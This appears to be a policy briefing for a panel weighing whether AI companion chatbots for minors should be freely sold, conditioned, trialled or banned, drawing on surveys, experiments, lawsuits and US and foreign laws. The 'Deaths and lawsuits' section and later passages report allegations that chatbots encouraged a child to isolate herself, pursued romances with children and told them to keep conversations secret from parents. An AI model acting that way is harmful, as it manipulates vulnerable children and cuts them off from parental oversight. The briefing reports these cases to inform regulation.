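Gallup's survey is the largest, with 15,925 interviews between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33 per cent of respondents had used AI as a companion or friend. The figure has two weaknesses for the panel's purpose. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that Gallup did not choose participants at random in 14 of the 16 countries, so the true share could be higher or lower. The survey also excluded children under 15 and included adults up to 22.

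After adjusting for other factors, Gallup's researchers found that companion users had about 70 per cent higher odds of being very lonely than non-users. If 30 per cent of young people are very lonely, that means about 38 per cent of companion users and 26 per cent of everyone else. But the same gap would appear if chatbots had no effect on loneliness but 41 per cent of very lonely young people had tried one, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that the researchers say they can't tell whether companions make young people lonelier or lonely young people are more likely to try them.

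The best figures for younger children come from a 2026 report by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents. It found that 86 per cent of those aged 9 to 17 interact with AI and that 37 per cent have discussed their feelings or personal problems with a chatbot, according to Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). These figures cover every kind of chatbot, so they don't show how many children have an AI friend.

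#### Experiments on adults

OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week randomised trial in 2025 with nearly 1,000 adults. The people who used ChatGPT most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, according to RTTNews' *Teens Feel More Comfortable Talking To AI Than Talking To Real People*. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but participants largely decided how long to talk, so the finding about heavy use is a correlation, like Gallup's. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show what would have happened without it.

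Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues did compare users with non-users, and their results are the best evidence for companions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools could fight the loneliness endemic* describes the experiments, in which people recruited online rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale. Among about 1,100 people, those given a companion app became 16 points less lonely over a week. In a second experiment with 600 people, 15 minutes with a companion reduced loneliness by 20 points and 15 minutes with a real person by 19. Watching YouTube or doing nothing didn't help. A companion also reduced loneliness by 24 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary AI assistant.

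These effects are large but short-term. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) sums up the study's answer to whether chatbots make people less lonely as "a pretty clear no". The study only observed people, so it can't rule out other causes as well as De Freitas's experiments can. Both results could be true, because chatting with a bot may make someone feel better at first but lonelier a year later if it replaces calling friends.

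Nobody seems to have published a trial that gave children a companion chatbot and followed them for months. Results from adults could mislead in either direction. A 13-year-old is still learning how friendship works, so a chatbot that stands in for a friend might harm or help them more than it would an adult, depending on how good it is.

#### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families have sued after a child's death. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. Her family alleges that the chatbots encouraged her to isolate herself. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports of similar behaviour, including chatbots pursuing romances with children and telling them to keep it secret.

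A list of cases can't show how often this happens. The committee quotes an estimate that about half of American teenagers use companion chatbots, so many of the teenagers who die by suicide would have used one even if chatbots never contributed. The transcripts are more useful than the count, because a panel can see from them, without a trial, whether a chatbot urged a child to hide something from their parents.

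### Alternatives, gains and costs

Friends and parents are still the main alternative to chatbots. In early 2026 the pollster Ipsos BVA asked 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland whom they found it easy to talk to about mental health and personal matters. The Express Tribune's *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that 68 per cent named friends, 61 per cent parents, 51 per cent a chatbot and 37 per cent psychologists. A government that wants troubled teenagers to get help therefore has some reason to ask why so few young people find psychologists easy to talk to.

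It could also pay people to listen. If De Freitas's results hold for teenagers, 15 minutes with a person would do as much good as 15 minutes with a companion chatbot. But giving 10,000 lonely teenagers a 15-minute call every night would take 625 people working four-hour shifts, and a chatbot could do it for very little money. The need for a chatbot is strongest where no government will pay people to make the calls.

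A panel shouldn't rely on teenagers' own ratings to compare these remedies. In Gallup's survey, young people who scrolled through online content when lonely rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. But De Freitas's participants got no benefit from YouTube.

Companies gain from a large market. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) counts more than 16 million daily users of English-language companion apps. A company funded by subscriptions or advertising also earns more when a child keeps coming back than when the child makes a friend at school and deletes the app.

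Some of the burden falls on people who don't use companion chatbots. A friend may see less of a heavy user, and adults may have to prove their age to use a chatbot. The collective trap that keeps students on TikTok is probably weaker for companion chatbots, since a child without an AI friend doesn't fall behind in class.

A company can quickly withdraw a companion chatbot from sale, but a child who has become attached to it may take the loss hard, and a teenager who has spent two years avoiding people can't get that time back. A mistaken ban is easier to correct, though some lonely children would have gone without help in the meantime.

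### Four options

**Free sale.** No study has shown that companions harm the average child, and one set of experiments found large benefits in adults. Parents know their children better than legislators do. Age checks would also make companies collect identity documents from millions of people. The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still sees risks to privacy and free expression in the GUARD Act after senators narrowed it. The main difficulty with free sale is that parents can't supervise conversations they don't see, and some chatbots have allegedly told children to keep those conversations secret.

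**Conditions.** Legislators can ban the features that appear in the worst transcripts and leave the rest. Rules about features can also cover ChatGPT, which a ban on companion apps might miss. But flattery, memory and professed affection may be what makes a companion comforting, so strict conditions could remove the benefit too.

**Limited trials** are the only option designed to produce the missing evidence about children. If loneliness scores vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 400 teenagers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference, which is affordable. A trial couldn't measure rare, serious harm, though. If one teenager in 10,000 came to serious harm in a year and companions doubled that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 in each group for the same chance of detecting the increase.

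The case for banning companion chatbots for minors is that children can't judge a product designed to win their affection, nobody has shown that it helps them, and the worst outcome is death. Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab concluded in 2025 that no AI companion was safe for anyone under 18, according to Futurism. Most teenagers would lose little from a ban, and companies could still sell to adults. But a ban would most harm the few children who have nobody else, and some of them would turn to general chatbots or to apps that ignore the law.

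### What lawmakers and companies have decided

As of December 2026, American lawmakers and companies have mostly chosen conditions, as the table shows.

| Decision | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Requires reminders that the chatbot is AI, and a protocol for suicidal users | In force since January 2026 |
| California, Adam's Law | Sets time limits, parental controls, risk assessments and audits | Signed in September; most duties start in July 2027 |
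| New York's law | Bans "unsafe" companion features for minors | Signed in October; starts in January 2027 |
| GUARD Act | Would ban companions for minors | Passed a Senate committee; not enacted |
| Character.AI's age limit | Bars users under 18 | Announced in October 2025 |

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, passed by votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law limits children to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day with a companion chatbot, unless a linked parent account changes the setting. Companies must also try to stop their chatbots from simulating romance, claiming to have feelings, or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support.

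New York went further. Its law covers chatbots in general, with exceptions such as customer service. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a chatbot talking to a minor may not claim a personal relationship, flatter the user, or use personal information that the user gave it more than 12 hours earlier. A chatbot that follows these rules would not be a companion by the overnight test, so New York has in effect banned companion chatbots for minors while still letting them use other chatbots. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, says in Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could make it hard to enforce. Georgia, Oregon and Washington have also passed chatbot laws, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That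 Interact With Kids* (2026).

In Congress, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 in April, after limiting its age checks to companion chatbots. The House passed a different package on children's online safety in June. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills that conflict with the House package, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. None of these became law in 2026, according to National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026). Unless Congress acts before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

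Regulators abroad have acted too. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop using Italians' data, partly because the app didn't check ages, and later fined the developer €5 million. Australia's online safety regulator registered codes in 2025 that require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. The EU's AI Act doesn't specifically ban companion chatbots, but its ban on exploiting people's vulnerability due to age could apply to some of them.

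Other companies kept their under-18 users and added controls. By July 2026, OpenAI let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive a warning if its system detected acute distress, and Meta let parents set daily time limits. OpenAI and Common Sense Media also proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, but dropped it after child safety groups objected to the process.

### What those decisions left out

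California's legislative committee did some of a panel's work when it defined the product, described benefits as well as harms, and recorded who supported and opposed the bill. But neither state's law requires a company to show that children need its companion chatbot, so both laws are risk tests.

They also didn't compare other remedies. Nobody had to ask whether the money companies will spend on audits and age checks would do more good paying people to answer a helpline. Legislators consulted families and advocacy groups, but they don't seem to have convened a panel of teenagers, who could have explained what they get from the apps.

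California's law will produce some evidence. Companies must assess the risks of a new companion before they release it, and the first independent audits are due by January 2029. But the audits check whether companies obey the law, and a company could obey all of it while its users grew lonelier.

### What the panel could decide now

The transcripts are alarming enough for the panel to immediately forbid some features in every chatbot that children use, including sexual or romantic role play, encouraging secrecy, and discouraging a child from seeking help. Even most supporters of free sale would struggle to defend these features.

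It could also find that children in general haven't been shown to need companion chatbots. For the small group with no friend or trusted adult, the need is plausible but unproven.

The choice between conditions and a temporary halt is partly a value judgement. Members who think a company should prove a benefit before it sells to children will prefer a halt, while those who expect lonely teenagers to find a chatbot anyway will prefer conditions. On balance, a halt with an exception for trials seems better, because most teenagers would lose little and the trials could show whether companions help. It would work only if the rules on features also covered general chatbots, since otherwise many users would move to those.

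The panel would have to leave several questions open: whether companions reduce loneliness for longer than a week, whether they help particular groups such as severely isolated teenagers, and how often they contribute to serious harm. It could set a review for 1 July 2028, a year after most of California's rules start, and ask for this evidence by then:

1. A six-month randomised trial with 1,600 volunteers aged 13 to 17 whose parents consent. A quarter would get a companion with the banned features removed, a quarter an ordinary assistant, a quarter regular calls from a trained person, and a quarter a place on a waiting list.
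2. Reports of serious harm, together with the number of children using each product, so that researchers can calculate rates.
3. A comparison of teenagers' loneliness in New York and California with that in states without such laws, before and after the rules start.
4. A survey of how many minors get past the age checks.
5. The answers of teenagers, users and non-users alike, on whether they would prefer a world without companions.

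The members should decide in advance what would change their minds. They might allow supervised sale if the companion beat the ordinary assistant by at least five points after six months without reducing the time teenagers spent with friends. If the calls worked as well as the companion, the government would have to decide whether to pay for them.

They also need a rule for what happens if the evidence never arrives. Companies would have little reason to cooperate with a trial if the halt then expired, and the halt's supporters would have no reason to want a trial if it continued indefinitely. The panel could let the halt continue for one more year and then end unless legislators voted to renew it.
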